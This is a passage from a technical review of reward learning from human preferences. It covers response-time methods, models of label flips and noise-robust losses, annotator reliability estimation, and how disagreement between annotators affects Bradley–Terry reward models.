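The new quantity r is a rough first estimate of Δ and can come from an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. If t is too low, the observed times exceed it by 0.08 on average, and the correction subtracts that excess multiplied by r. With a poor first estimate of r = 1.5, the result is 2.10 instead of 2.41. The remaining error is the error in t times the error in r, divided by t. It is zero if either estimate is right and small if both are roughly right. Statisticians call a loss with this protection Neyman-orthogonal. In one version of the method, the developer fits t and r on half of the data and the final reward model on the other half.

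For rewards that are linear in known features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the variance of the ordinary choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the variance of their own estimate grows only polynomially. The last two columns of the table show the same pattern for a single pair. Their result applies to comparisons drawn at random, whereas the guarantee in the 2024 bandit paper covered repeated answers to a fixed set of questions. Sawarni and colleagues' result does, however, assume that everyone shares one reward function.

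All the response times in their experiments were simulated. Even in the most realistic test, which used prompts and pictures from Pick-a-Pic, a data set of preferences between generated images, an existing scoring model supplied the true rewards and the drift-diffusion model generated both choices and times. The new loss gave the most accurate rewards throughout. In one set of tests on randomly generated neural-network rewards, it cut the mean squared error from 20.2 to 10.1 at the highest barrier. Decisions improved less. Regret, the reward lost by picking the worse option on new pairs, fell from 0.376 to 0.309, but the uncorrected loss already achieved 0.317, so most of that gain came from having times at all. The experiments show that the method works well if people decide as the drift-diffusion model assumes, but they can't test that assumption.

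### Ranking answers by speed

*ResponseRank*, whose authors include Metz and Hüllermeier, makes the much weaker assumption that faster answers indicate stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, called a stratum. A stratum might contain all of one annotator's comparisons of texts of similar length.

The method sorts the comparisons in each stratum from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary item with strength zero at the bottom. The strength of a real comparison is the score of the chosen reply minus the score of the rejected one. Training then maximizes the probability of this order under the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking from the top down and picks each next item with probability proportional to e^strength.

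If two comparisons have strengths of 2 and 0.85 on the Bradley–Terry scale and the person answered the stronger one faster, the probability of the ranking is 0.69 × 0.70 = 0.48. If they answered it more slowly, the probability is 0.22 × 0.88 = 0.19, so the loss is higher. Training raises the strength of the faster comparison relative to the slower one. With only one comparison in a stratum, the loss is exactly the Bradley–Terry loss, so a developer can mix timed and untimed data. Because only the order of response times counts, a ten-minute break in the middle of a comparison does no more damage than any other delay that makes the response the slowest in its stratum.

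In tests on synthetic data, *ResponseRank* needed 61–83% of the comparisons to match a Bradley–Terry model trained on all of them. The simulated annotators worked at different speeds. A competing method that ignored these differences and converted response times into preference strengths with a fixed formula did worse than Bradley–Terry.

Using response times that carry no information can make accuracy worse than ignoring response times altogether. With drift-diffusion data and annotators of equal speed, accuracy was 75.8% for Bradley–Terry, which doesn't use response times, and 78.0% for *ResponseRank*. When the researchers shuffled the times at random, *ResponseRank*'s accuracy fell to 68.4%, about seven percentage points below Bradley–Terry.

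In the only test with real response times, they worked about as well as random numbers. The researchers trained reward models on MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, and grouped comparisons by annotator and by text length. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models, the version with response times scored 47.2%, a version that ranked comparisons in random order scored 47.7%, and Bradley–Terry scored 52.6%. On held-out MultiPref data, the version with response times scored 72.4% and the random version scored 72.2%. Both beat the main Bradley–Terry baseline, which scored 70.9%, so the ranking loss itself seems to have reduced overfitting.

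The paper's explanation is that MultiPref's timer measured more than the time annotators took to choose between responses. It also included the time they spent rating helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, stating how strong their preference was and justifying it. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that timing only the choice would help with text.

Two other real signals from MultiPref did better in the same method. Stated strength (clear or slight) scored 53.2%, which is not significantly above Bradley–Terry. Agreement among the four annotators scored 55.6%, and with this signal the method matched the final Bradley–Terry score using about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needs four annotations to measure agreement, so this is not a 30% saving in labour. The remaining tests, on simulated robots and driving, measured strength by simulated returns.

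### When people's preferences differ

All of these methods become less reliable when a data set pools answers from people who want different things. Suppose a third of people strongly prefer A (Δ = 3) and two thirds mildly prefer B (Δ = −1). The average Δ is 0.33, which favours A. But people pick A only 41% of the time, so a choice-only reward model estimates −0.18, which favours B. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives −0.28, which also favours B.

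Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that response times can nevertheless recover the average Δ, even when people are anonymous and each answers only once. They multiply each answer by a weight that depends on its time. With the barrier at 1, an answer after a third of a time unit has a weight of 2.0 and an answer after a full unit has a weight of about 0.16, so the quick answers of the strong minority count for more than the slow answers of the mild majority. They choose the weights so that each person's weighted answer equals that person's Δ on average, whatever Δ is, and averaging over people then gives the average Δ.

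The method requires everyone to have the same barrier, which it estimates from the distribution of response times. In simulations, its error kept shrinking with more data, while the error of the choice-only estimate levelled off. On 98 people's real choices between money now and money later, the method's estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to the average preference, against 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. The gain was small because the choice-only estimate was already very close. The average preference was itself calculated from estimates based on each participant's choices alone, so the comparison tested whether anonymous response times can substitute for knowing who gave which answer.

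Giving faster choices more weight creates a practical risk, because a bored annotator who clicks immediately looks exactly like someone with an extremely strong preference. That annotator then has more influence than anyone who read the replies.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, predict a new person's choices from a handful of that person's answers, without retraining the model. Using 42 people's real choices between pairs of foods, they trained a small language model (GPT-2) on most participants and tested it on a group left out of training. With 16 example answers, adding response times raised accuracy on this group from 63.1% to 70.5%. In simulations, accuracy rose from 69.4% to 87.5% on new kinds of people but fell from 92.5% to 90.5% on familiar kinds.

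Sun and colleagues describe adaptation from choices alone as fundamentally impossible, but their proof covers only a simplified one-layer transformer that applies a fixed linear rule to a summary of the answers. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, ordinary logistic regression would recover a person's rewards from enough varied choices by that person. The experiments suggest that response times make adaptation easier when there are few examples, which is useful even without the impossibility claim.

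### What else affects the time

The real data sets on which response times helped involve amounts of money or familiar foods, which people can take in at a glance. People take much longer to read a language model's replies than to choose between them. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that non-decision time may depend on the text, but state in an appendix that a small error in correcting for it has only a higher-order effect on the learned reward. That seems too optimistic. If the developer overlooks a fixed delay, the observed times and the estimated mean time are too long by the same amount, so the delay cancels out of the correction T − t. The estimate becomes the average of Y divided by the sum of the average of T and the delay. When Δ is 3, an overlooked delay of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 2.3.

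A constant delay at least keeps pairs in the right order. This may be why not knowing the non-decision time made little difference in the 2024 bandit paper's simulations, where the algorithms only had to find the best option. The simulations used parameters fitted to real people's choices and response times in three data sets. Reading time, however, varies with length, so overlooking it would make strong preferences between long replies look mild. For example, if a pair of long replies has a Δ of 3 and an overlooked reading time of 1 unit, the estimate is 0.75, which is lower than for a pair of one-line replies with a Δ of 1 and no delay.

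Grouping comparisons by length, as *ResponseRank* did, removes only part of this variation. A developer could also start the timer after the person finishes reading, but people may well decide while they read.

Individual differences are easier to handle if the data record who gave each answer. A cautious person has a higher barrier and is both slower and more consistent. With Δ at 1, raising the barrier from 1 to 2 increases the mean time from 0.76 to 1.93 and the chance of picking A from 88% to 98%. When comparing different people, then, a slow answer may reflect caution rather than doubt. Comparing each annotator only with themselves avoids this problem if their caution stays constant. Their caution may change as they get tired, so Metz and colleagues suggest tracking how response times change over a session.

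Distraction is harder to correct. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* names it as a limitation for crowdsourced data and proposes eye-tracking to filter out unreliable answers. Response times are free to collect, and adding eye-tracking would lose much of that advantage. Capping long response times, or using only the order of the times, limits the damage from someone who walks away but does not help with careless fast clicks.

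Even a perfect measurement of decision time can mislead if the person is unsure or mistaken about the facts. The person in the medicine example, who only half remembers the dose, will hesitate, and the drift-diffusion model will wrongly estimate Δ as close to zero. Someone who misremembers the dose with complete confidence will answer quickly, and the model will estimate a strong preference for the wrong dose.

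## Random error in answers

Sometimes the answer in a data set isn't the one the person meant to give. People click the wrong button, lose concentration halfway through a reply or misread a number, and a camera may mistake a nod for a shake of the head. Metz and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty irreducible, which is true of individual answers because nobody can predict the next slip. But the developer can usually still learn the reward by collecting more answers.

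### The next answer and the reward

Take replies A and B again, with Δ at 0.85 and the person picking A 70% of the time. If a developer collects n independent answers to this comparison, the standard error of the estimated Δ (the typical size of its error) is about

1 / √(n × 0.70 × 0.30)

This falls from 0.22 after 100 answers to 0.02 after 10,000, but the next answer gets no easier to predict. Its entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin toss, stays at 0.88 bits.

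Noise therefore determines how many answers the developer needs to estimate Δ to a given precision, but the error in the estimate still shrinks towards zero as the developer collects more answers. This assumes that the developer knows how Δ and the noise together produce an answer. If the developer gets that wrong, more answers bring the estimate closer to a wrong value of Δ.

### Flipped answers

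The simplest model of slips says that the interface records the opposite of the intended answer with a fixed probability e. It then records A in two cases: the person meant A and didn't slip, or meant B and did. Adding the two probabilities gives

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With e = 0.1, the 70% for A becomes 66%.

Averaging removes errors that scatter evenly around the true value, like those of the kitchen scale or a noisy sensor, but it doesn't remove the error caused by flipped choices. The share of A answers approaches 0.66 instead of 0.70, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model then estimates Δ as 0.66 instead of 0.85. (The two 0.66 figures match by coincidence.) The error is larger for stronger preferences. With the same flip rate, a Δ of 2 looks like 1.42 and a Δ of 4 looks like 2.05. No preference can look stronger than 2.20, because the interface records even the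 clearest one wrongly 10% of the time.

A developer who knows e can correct for the flips by computing p = (p′ − e) / (1 − 2e), but needs more answers to reach the same precision as without flips. A Δ of 0.85 takes about 1.7 times as many. A Δ of 4 takes about nine times as many, because the rare B answers that would show how strong the preference is are hard to distinguish from the slips.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), one of the papers that established the modern form of reward learning, already included such a correction. It assumes that people answer uniformly at random 10% of the time, because their chance of a mistake doesn't fall to zero however large the reward difference is. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so this corresponds to an e of 0.05. The paper doesn't explain the choice of 10%. *Models of human preference for learning reward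 functions* (2022) also tries a constant chance of a random answer, but fits it to the data.

Researchers who simulate human feedback often include both sources of randomness. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, simulates a teacher that chooses by a Bradley–Terry rule, with a parameter β controlling how random the choices are, and then separately flips some of the answers. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) uses the same model to simulate crowds in which most members have error rates between 15% and 40%. This range is meant to resemble the 12% to 37% that an earlier study measured in real people.

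### Finding the flip rate

Answers to a single comparison can't reveal e, however many there are. If 66% of the answers favour A, all of these explanations fit perfectly:

| Flip rate e | Intended share for A | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.19 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.34 | 1.00 | infinite |

The last row describes someone who always prefers A but makes a mistake a third of the time. Checking how often a person repeats an answer doesn't help either, because that rate also depends only on p′.

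Questions with a known answer help estimate the error rate e. If one reply answers the question and the other is gibberish, nearly every vote for the gibberish is a slip, so the share of such votes estimates e. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which people rated how similar two responses were, included pairs of identical responses to test whether annotators recognised them. A few dozen such items give only a rough estimate. If people got 46 out of 48 right, the estimated error rate would be about 4%, but anything from about 1% to 14% would be plausible. People may also slip less on such obvious items than on two long replies that differ in one detail.

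A developer can also look for flips by comparing several pairs, because reward differences add up. Suppose A beats B by 2 and B beats a third reply, C, by 2, so that A beats C by 4. With e = 0.1, the data will show A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and A over C 89% of the time. A reward model that ignores flips, fitted to the first two figures, would give differences of 1.42 each and predict that A beats C 94% of the time. The shortfall is evidence of flips, but only indirect evidence, because a choice curve that differs slightly from the Bradley–Terry shape could also produce it.

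The third way to estimate error rates is to have several people answer the same questions. Suppose each question has one right answer and three annotators make independent errors at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The first and second will agree on 74% of the questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. For any two annotators with error rates e₁ and e₂, twice the agreement rate minus one equals (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). The three agreement rates therefore give three equations, which can be solved for all three error rates without knowing any of the right answers, provided the annotators do better than chance. Two annotators are not enough, because they give only one equation for two unknowns.

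### Estimating each annotator's reliability

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene turned this idea into a general method. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply it to preference data in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They give each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of the probability of each recorded answer (A, B or tie) for each possible true answer. The matrix can therefore represent habits, such as calling too many pairs a tie, as well as slips.

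The method has to find the true answers and the matrices together, so it alternates between them:

1. Given the current matrices, it calculates how probable each possible true answer is for every comparison.
2. Given those probabilities, it re-estimates how often each annotator gives each answer when A, B or a tie is correct.
3. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

This is the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. Its answer can differ from the majority's. Ignoring ties, suppose one annotator who is right 90% of the time picks A, and two who are each right 60% of the time pick B. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, A's weight is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and B's is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so A is correct with probability 0.80.

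Huang and colleagues define an annotator's reliability as the chance of giving the correct answer, averaged over the cases where the truth is A, B or a tie, so random guessing would score 0.33. Average reliability was 0.646 for MultiPref and 0.617 for HelpSteer2, another preference data set. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of annotations as one annotator, although one position may well mix several people.

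They then used three methods to train language models on the inferred answers, dropping the inferred ties and giving less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagreed. One method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Of 36 benchmark scores, 32 improved over simple vote-pooling, 15 of them significantly. With DPO, Llama-3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. For Llama, the reliability estimates mattered more than the weights. It scored 45.4% when trained without the weights, and 42.5%, below ordinary DPO, when trained with the weights but with votes pooled equally.

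Some of this gain may come from dropping ambiguous data. The EM method produced ties on 29% of MultiPref comparisons, compared with 12% for vote-pooling. Dropping the answers that annotators had marked as least confident raised the Arena-Hard score to 45.2%, an increase about half as large as the full gain.

The method needs many answers from each person. Some MultiPref annotators had estimated reliabilities below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled very few comparisons. The method also assumes that every comparison has a true preference, so it treats minority tastes as errors and gives people with unusual but stable tastes low reliability scores. It does this even though Huang and colleagues describe the true preference as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer.

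*Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) models errors in approval or disapproval of single actions, rather than in comparisons. When the best action isn't obvious, a trainer may praise a worse one, criticise the best one or say nothing. The method estimates a model of the trainer's feedback with approximate expectation-maximisation (EM), because the exact calculation is intractable.

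### Losses that allow for flips

If the developer has an estimate of e, the training loss can correct for it. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, combine the ordinary loss for the recorded answer with the loss for the opposite answer:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(recorded) − e × loss(opposite)] / (1 − 2e)

At Δ = 0.85, the ordinary loss is 0.36 for A and 1.20 for B. With e = 0.1, the corrected losses are 0.25 and 1.31. If the person meant A, the interface records A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1.31 = 0.36. This equals the ordinary loss for A without flips, and the two are equal at every other value of Δ too. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that training with this loss needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data as training without flips. The factor is 1.6 when e is 0.1, 6 when e is 0.3 and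 25 when e is 0.4.

A more common method adds the opposite loss instead of subtracting it. The "conservative" loss, also known as label smoothing, is (1 − e) × loss(recorded) + e × loss(opposite). This treats each click as a soft label of 90%, which pulls Δ towards zero when the flips have already pulled it too far that way. In the example, the conservative loss gives a Δ of 0.52, which is further from 0.85 than the 0.66 that comes from ignoring flips. It can still help in practice because it stops a neural network from fitting individual wrong answers too closely. In one of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments, a language model learned to write positive film reviews from comparisons of which 40% had been flipped. It earned a mean reward of 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.94 with the corrected loss, compared with 0.99 with clean data.

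Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a different loss:

loss = −log [(e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)], where a = e / (1 − e)

In this formula, Δ is the score of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected one, and the e in e^Δ is Euler's number, not the flip rate. Apart from a constant, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the label-flip model gives to the recorded answer. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered and rejected this likelihood because its average doesn't equal the loss without flips. Their objection concerns the loss's value, not the location of its minimum. With the correct flip rate e, the minimum for our pair is at 0.85, as it should be.

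The two losses treat surprising answers differently. Suppose the current scores put one reply 4 points behind the other and the person picks it anyway. The ordinary loss has a gradient of 0.98 towards that answer. With e = 0.1, Wang and colleagues' loss has a gradient of only 0.12, because the answer is probably a slip. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' loss has a larger gradient than the ordinary one and relies on the other answers to compensate.

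Wang and colleagues tested reward models by letting each one pick the best of 20 replies from a language model. A judge, GPT-5, then compared that choice with the language model's default reply. For summaries of Reddit posts with Llama-3.2-3B, the reward model's choice won this often:

| Extra answers flipped | Ordinary loss | Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' loss | Wang and colleagues' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
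| 0% | 79.4% | 77.3% | 82.8% |
| 20% | 76.4% | 77.7% | 83.2% |
| 40% | 69.1% | 68.6% | 77.5% |

The real flip rate is unknown even in the first row, because the original data contain errors too. The researchers therefore tuned e like any other training setting, an approach Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also recommend.

Guessing e too high can inflate the estimate of Δ. Wang and colleagues argue that it does no harm, but their proof assumes that, without noise, people would always pick the better reply. Suppose instead that nobody answers our pair by mistake and people pick A 70% of the time. A developer who sets e to 0.2 will estimate Δ as 1.61, almost twice the true value, and one who sets it to 0.3 will get an infinite estimate. The reward model still ranks A above B, so the problem would hardly show up in best-of-20 selection.

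The same assumption affects what a "noise rate" means. Wang and colleagues cite rates of 20% to 40% for real preference data. Their definition counts the 30% of answers that favour B on our pair as noise. In the Bradley–Terry model with e = 0, none of those answers are mistakes, and their share indicates that A is only moderately better.

### What noise reveals about size

If someone always picked the better reply, however small the difference, their choices would show only how the replies rank. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 would predict the same choices as scores of 1, 2 and 100. With Bradley–Terry noise, people pick the worse reply 30% of the time when the score difference Δ is 0.85 and 12% of the time when it is 2, so the rate of inconsistent answers shows how large the difference is. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compares this with Elo ratings in chess, which measure the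 gap between two players by how often the weaker one wins.

The size of the differences between scores matters for training a policy, because reinforcement learning maximises average reward. Suppose one policy always writes a reply that scores 1, while another writes replies that score 0 and 3 equally often. The second policy is better, with an average of 1.5. If the best reply scored 1.4 instead of 3, the second policy's average would be 0.7 and the first policy would be better, although the order of the three replies would be the same. Best-of-N sampling for a single prompt, by contrast, uses only the order.

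Errors in a person's choices reveal the size of the reward difference between two replies only if they become rarer as the difference grows, and only if the developer knows how quickly. If a person chose the worse reply 10% of the time regardless of the difference, every pair would show the same 90% to 10% split. In *B-Pref*'s model, choices reveal the reward difference multiplied by β, which is higher for more careful people, but not the two separately. A careful person and a careless one with the same tastes therefore appear to have rewards on different scales.

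Consistent choices can reveal more than a ranking of answers when the reward has a known structure. Suppose the score depends only on length and the number of factual errors. Someone who accepts one error to save 200 words, but not to save 100, treats an error as roughly as bad as 100 to 200 extra words. A large neural network imposes little such structure, so the sizes of its reward differences depend heavily on the assumed noise.

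### Asking the same person twice

There is little direct evidence on how noisy individual people's answers are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that, in widely used preference data sets, the same person rarely judges the same output twice. PRISM, in which people scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100, is an exception. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The paper found 44 cases in which someone gave scores at least 15 points apart to exactly the same prompt and reply. It selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so they don't show how common such changes are. Among all 683 pairs of identical or very similar items scored by the same person, 20% had scores at least 15 points apart, though small differences in the text may explain some of those gaps.

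The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* are closer to ordinary reward-model data. They also help estimate the maximum accuracy a reward model could reach on "much better" answers, which participants repeated 73.9% of the time. That maximum is about 85% if all those pairs were equally noisy, but only 74% if some were perfectly stable and the rest were answered at random. The paper's own reward model reached 72.8% on these answers, so it may be close to the maximum or about 12 points below it. There are also too few repeated pairs to estimate the maximum precisely.

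Other kinds of judgement look more stable, though far from perfect. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators rated some pairs of responses again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. Every new rating was within one point of the old one on a five-point scale. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), annotators judged images again after five months. Their new scores had a rank correlation of 0.788 with their old ones, compared with 0.673 between different annotators. Much of the apparent disagreement between people may therefore be variation within each person.

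Researchers on recommender systems have studied random error in answers for longer, because companies want to know how accurately they can predict customers' ratings. Jasberg and Sizov (2018), in *Neuroscientific User Models*, had people rate film trailers several times within a short period, with other tasks in between, and found that the ratings scattered around a central value. They also summarise earlier re-rating studies, which led to the idea of a "magic barrier", a limit on how accurate any recommender can be.

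The barrier follows from the way researchers usually measure accuracy. If a person's ratings of one film vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 stars, a recommender that knows the person's average exactly will still have a typical error of 0.5 stars (the root mean squared error). For any other recommender, squared errors add up:

measured error² = error about the person's average² + 0.5²

A measured error of 0.6 stars therefore means an error of only 0.33 stars about the average. Having people rate the same film twice gives an estimate of the barrier, because the difference between the two ratings has √2 times the standard deviation of a single rating. Jasberg and Sizov add that the barrier is itself uncertain, so small differences between recommenders with errors near it may be due to chance.

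The magic barrier limits how well a system can predict a single noisy rating. If researchers test the same recommender against the average of four ratings, the barrier falls from 0.5 to 0.25 stars. Similarly, a perfect reward model would be right almost every time on our pair if researchers tested it against the majority of many answers instead of single answers.

### What flipped labels do to trained models

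As long as the flip probability e is below one half, flips don't change which reply gets the majority. They make the differences between the replies' rewards smaller but don't change the order of the replies, so a reward model with enough data should still rank them correctly.

Experiments largely confirm this. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped labels in several preference data sets and found that reward models' accuracy hardly changed until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong, although their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that swapping 10% of the labels in a data set of conversations lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies fell much faster. For a reward model with 86 million parameters, the gap halved when about 16% of labels were swapped. For one with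 2 billion, it halved at about 33%. The label-flip formula predicts halving at 25% for near ties and earlier for clear preferences, so the larger model's gap shrank more slowly than the formula predicts. A network's scores also depend on its size and on how long it trains.

Accuracy is therefore a poor warning sign. Wu used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies, then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. Picking helped less as the share of swapped labels grew. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, picking with the reward model was no better than picking at random. Yet the scores this model gave its own picks still rose with the number of replies to choose from.

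As label noise increases, policies degrade slowly at first and then quickly. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that below a noise rate of 30%, ten percentage points of extra noise lowered the trained model's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The factor 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate, rises in a similar way, from about 6 at 30% to 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. Training with 45% noise still improved the model in both tasks the paper tested, but training on completely random labels made it worse.

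That paper compared three types of noise and found that only the noise rate mattered. Wu, however, found that it also matters a lot which pairs are mislabeled. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps almost destroyed the reward signal, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. But Wu swapped every label in the targeted group, which makes the errors on those pairs consistent rather than random. People probably do make more errors on close pairs, but not every time. The label-flip model can allow for this by giving each comparison its own flip rate e, but the developer must then estimate many rates instead of one, usually from a single answer per comparison.

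## Disagreement between people and unstable preferences

In a label-flip model, an unexpected answer counts as a mistake, but often the person meant it and simply has different tastes. Mistakes and differences in taste both look like noise when answers from different people are pooled.

### Two groups that look like one undecided person

Suppose 60% of people prefer the short reply A, with a Δ of 2, and the other 40% prefer the long reply B, with a Δ of −2. The first group picks A 88% of the time and the second group 12% of the time. Across everyone, the share of A answers is 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.58. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the pooled answers estimates Δ as 0.31, which is below the average Δ of 0.4 and represents a weak preference for A that nobody holds.

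With pooled answers, the entropy of the next answer stays at 0.98 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin toss. If the developer records which group each person belongs to and the reward model learns a separate Δ for each group, the entropy falls to 0.53 bits. Of the total variance of 0.244, 0.139 comes from differences between the groups and 0.105 from individual people's inconsistency. As in the example of the person in a hurry, recording one more variable removes uncertainty that seemed irreducible.

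The developer doesn't need to know the groups in advance if people answer more than once. Two answers to this pair from the same person agree 79% of the time, while answers from two different people agree 51% of the time. If everyone had a Δ of 0.31, both figures would be 51%. Collecting one answer per person can't reveal this difference, however many people take part.

A policy trained on the pooled reward would write short replies for everyone, including the 40% who strongly prefer long ones. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a game in which the player must choose a reply before learning who will judge it. Here, always choosing A wins 58% of the time, while choosing after learning the judge's group wins 88%.

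### How often annotators disagree, and about what

For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual annotations behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each reply from 1 to 5. The researchers called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better, unless every answer was a tie or a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. Some annotators significantly preferred one reply while others significantly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

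They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, often in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
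| Complexity, or how much expertise a reply assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's limited capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including invented facts | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than mistakes. The overall disagreement rate isn't enough to show this, because four annotators who all had a Δ of 2 would still disagree on 40% of pairs, almost exactly the MultiPref rate. The causes of disagreement and the strongly opposed preferences are better evidence. But the causes come from the researchers' reading of the replies, and when three of them labelled the same examples, they agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).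 Even if two replies differ mainly in length, the annotators may not have lasting preferences about length. Testing that would require asking them again.

Standard reward models do not reflect these divisions. Zhang and colleagues trained several based on Llama-3-8B and tested them on 500 new pairs of replies from each data set. One model, trained to predict aggregated HelpSteer2 scores, scored the two replies 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a preference, and 1.34 points apart when they strongly preferred opposite replies. The average gap was 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie.

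Training on every annotation instead of the majority label didn't solve the problem. In theory it should help, since a Bradley–Terry model with enough data would give A a probability of 58% in the two-group example. But a neural network is trained on only a few answers to each pair, so it has to predict from other pairs whether people would disagree, and the standard loss does little to train it to do this.

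On MultiPref, a language model prompted to judge pairs of replies picked a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When people disagreed over a pair in which one reply complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Replacing human annotators with such a judge would therefore hide the disagreement and favour one side of it.

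### What pooled comparisons converge to

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects the answers but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Examples include a person's identity, the day of the week, a passing error of judgement, and the instructions an annotator was following.

When people's preferences depend on context hidden from the reward model, a model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss provably ranks replies by their Borda count. A reply's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the other replies, and ranking by it corresponds to a well-known voting rule. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any reply any score.

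The Borda count can go against the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three replies in the order A, B, C, 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone answers without noise. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 0.60. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 0.70. A Bradley–Terry reward model therefore puts B ahead of A by about 0.3, although 60% of people prefer A. Without any comparisons involving C, the model would have put A ahead by 0.41. More feedback can thus change which of two replies the reward model scores higher, even if nobody's opinion of those two replies has changed.

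Annotators can also gain by lying. If the 60% falsely ranked C above B, the average for B would fall to 0.40 and A would win.

A choice also doesn't show how strongly someone prefers the chosen reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and find information about a grant for low-income students a small nuisance, while the low-income minority find it extremely valuable. A reward model trained on their pooled choices learns to favor replies that leave it out. They prove that even with unlimited data, no method can always recover even the order of the average utilities from anonymous comparisons alone. Pooling gives the right order if hidden context, such as a user's income, adds noise that is independent and has the same well-behaved distribution for every reply, but strong minority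 interests violate this condition. Response times can supply some of the missing information about preference strength, under strong assumptions.

### Learning a spread of scores

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a distribution of scores instead of a single one. In the simplest version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each reply, and the loss when someone picks A over B is

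loss = −log Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The 58% share in the two-group example fixes only the ratio inside the brackets, at 0.19. A mean difference of 0.4 with a combined spread of 2.1 fits as well as a mean difference of 0.1 with a spread of 0.5. Comparisons with other replies have to separate these possibilities. A reply that divides people will sometimes lose to poor replies and sometimes beat excellent ones.

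The spread describes how much a reply's value varies with the hidden context, not the reward model's lack of data, and it remains even with unlimited data. It doesn't identify the hidden context, so it can't distinguish two groups with opposite tastes from one group of inconsistent people.

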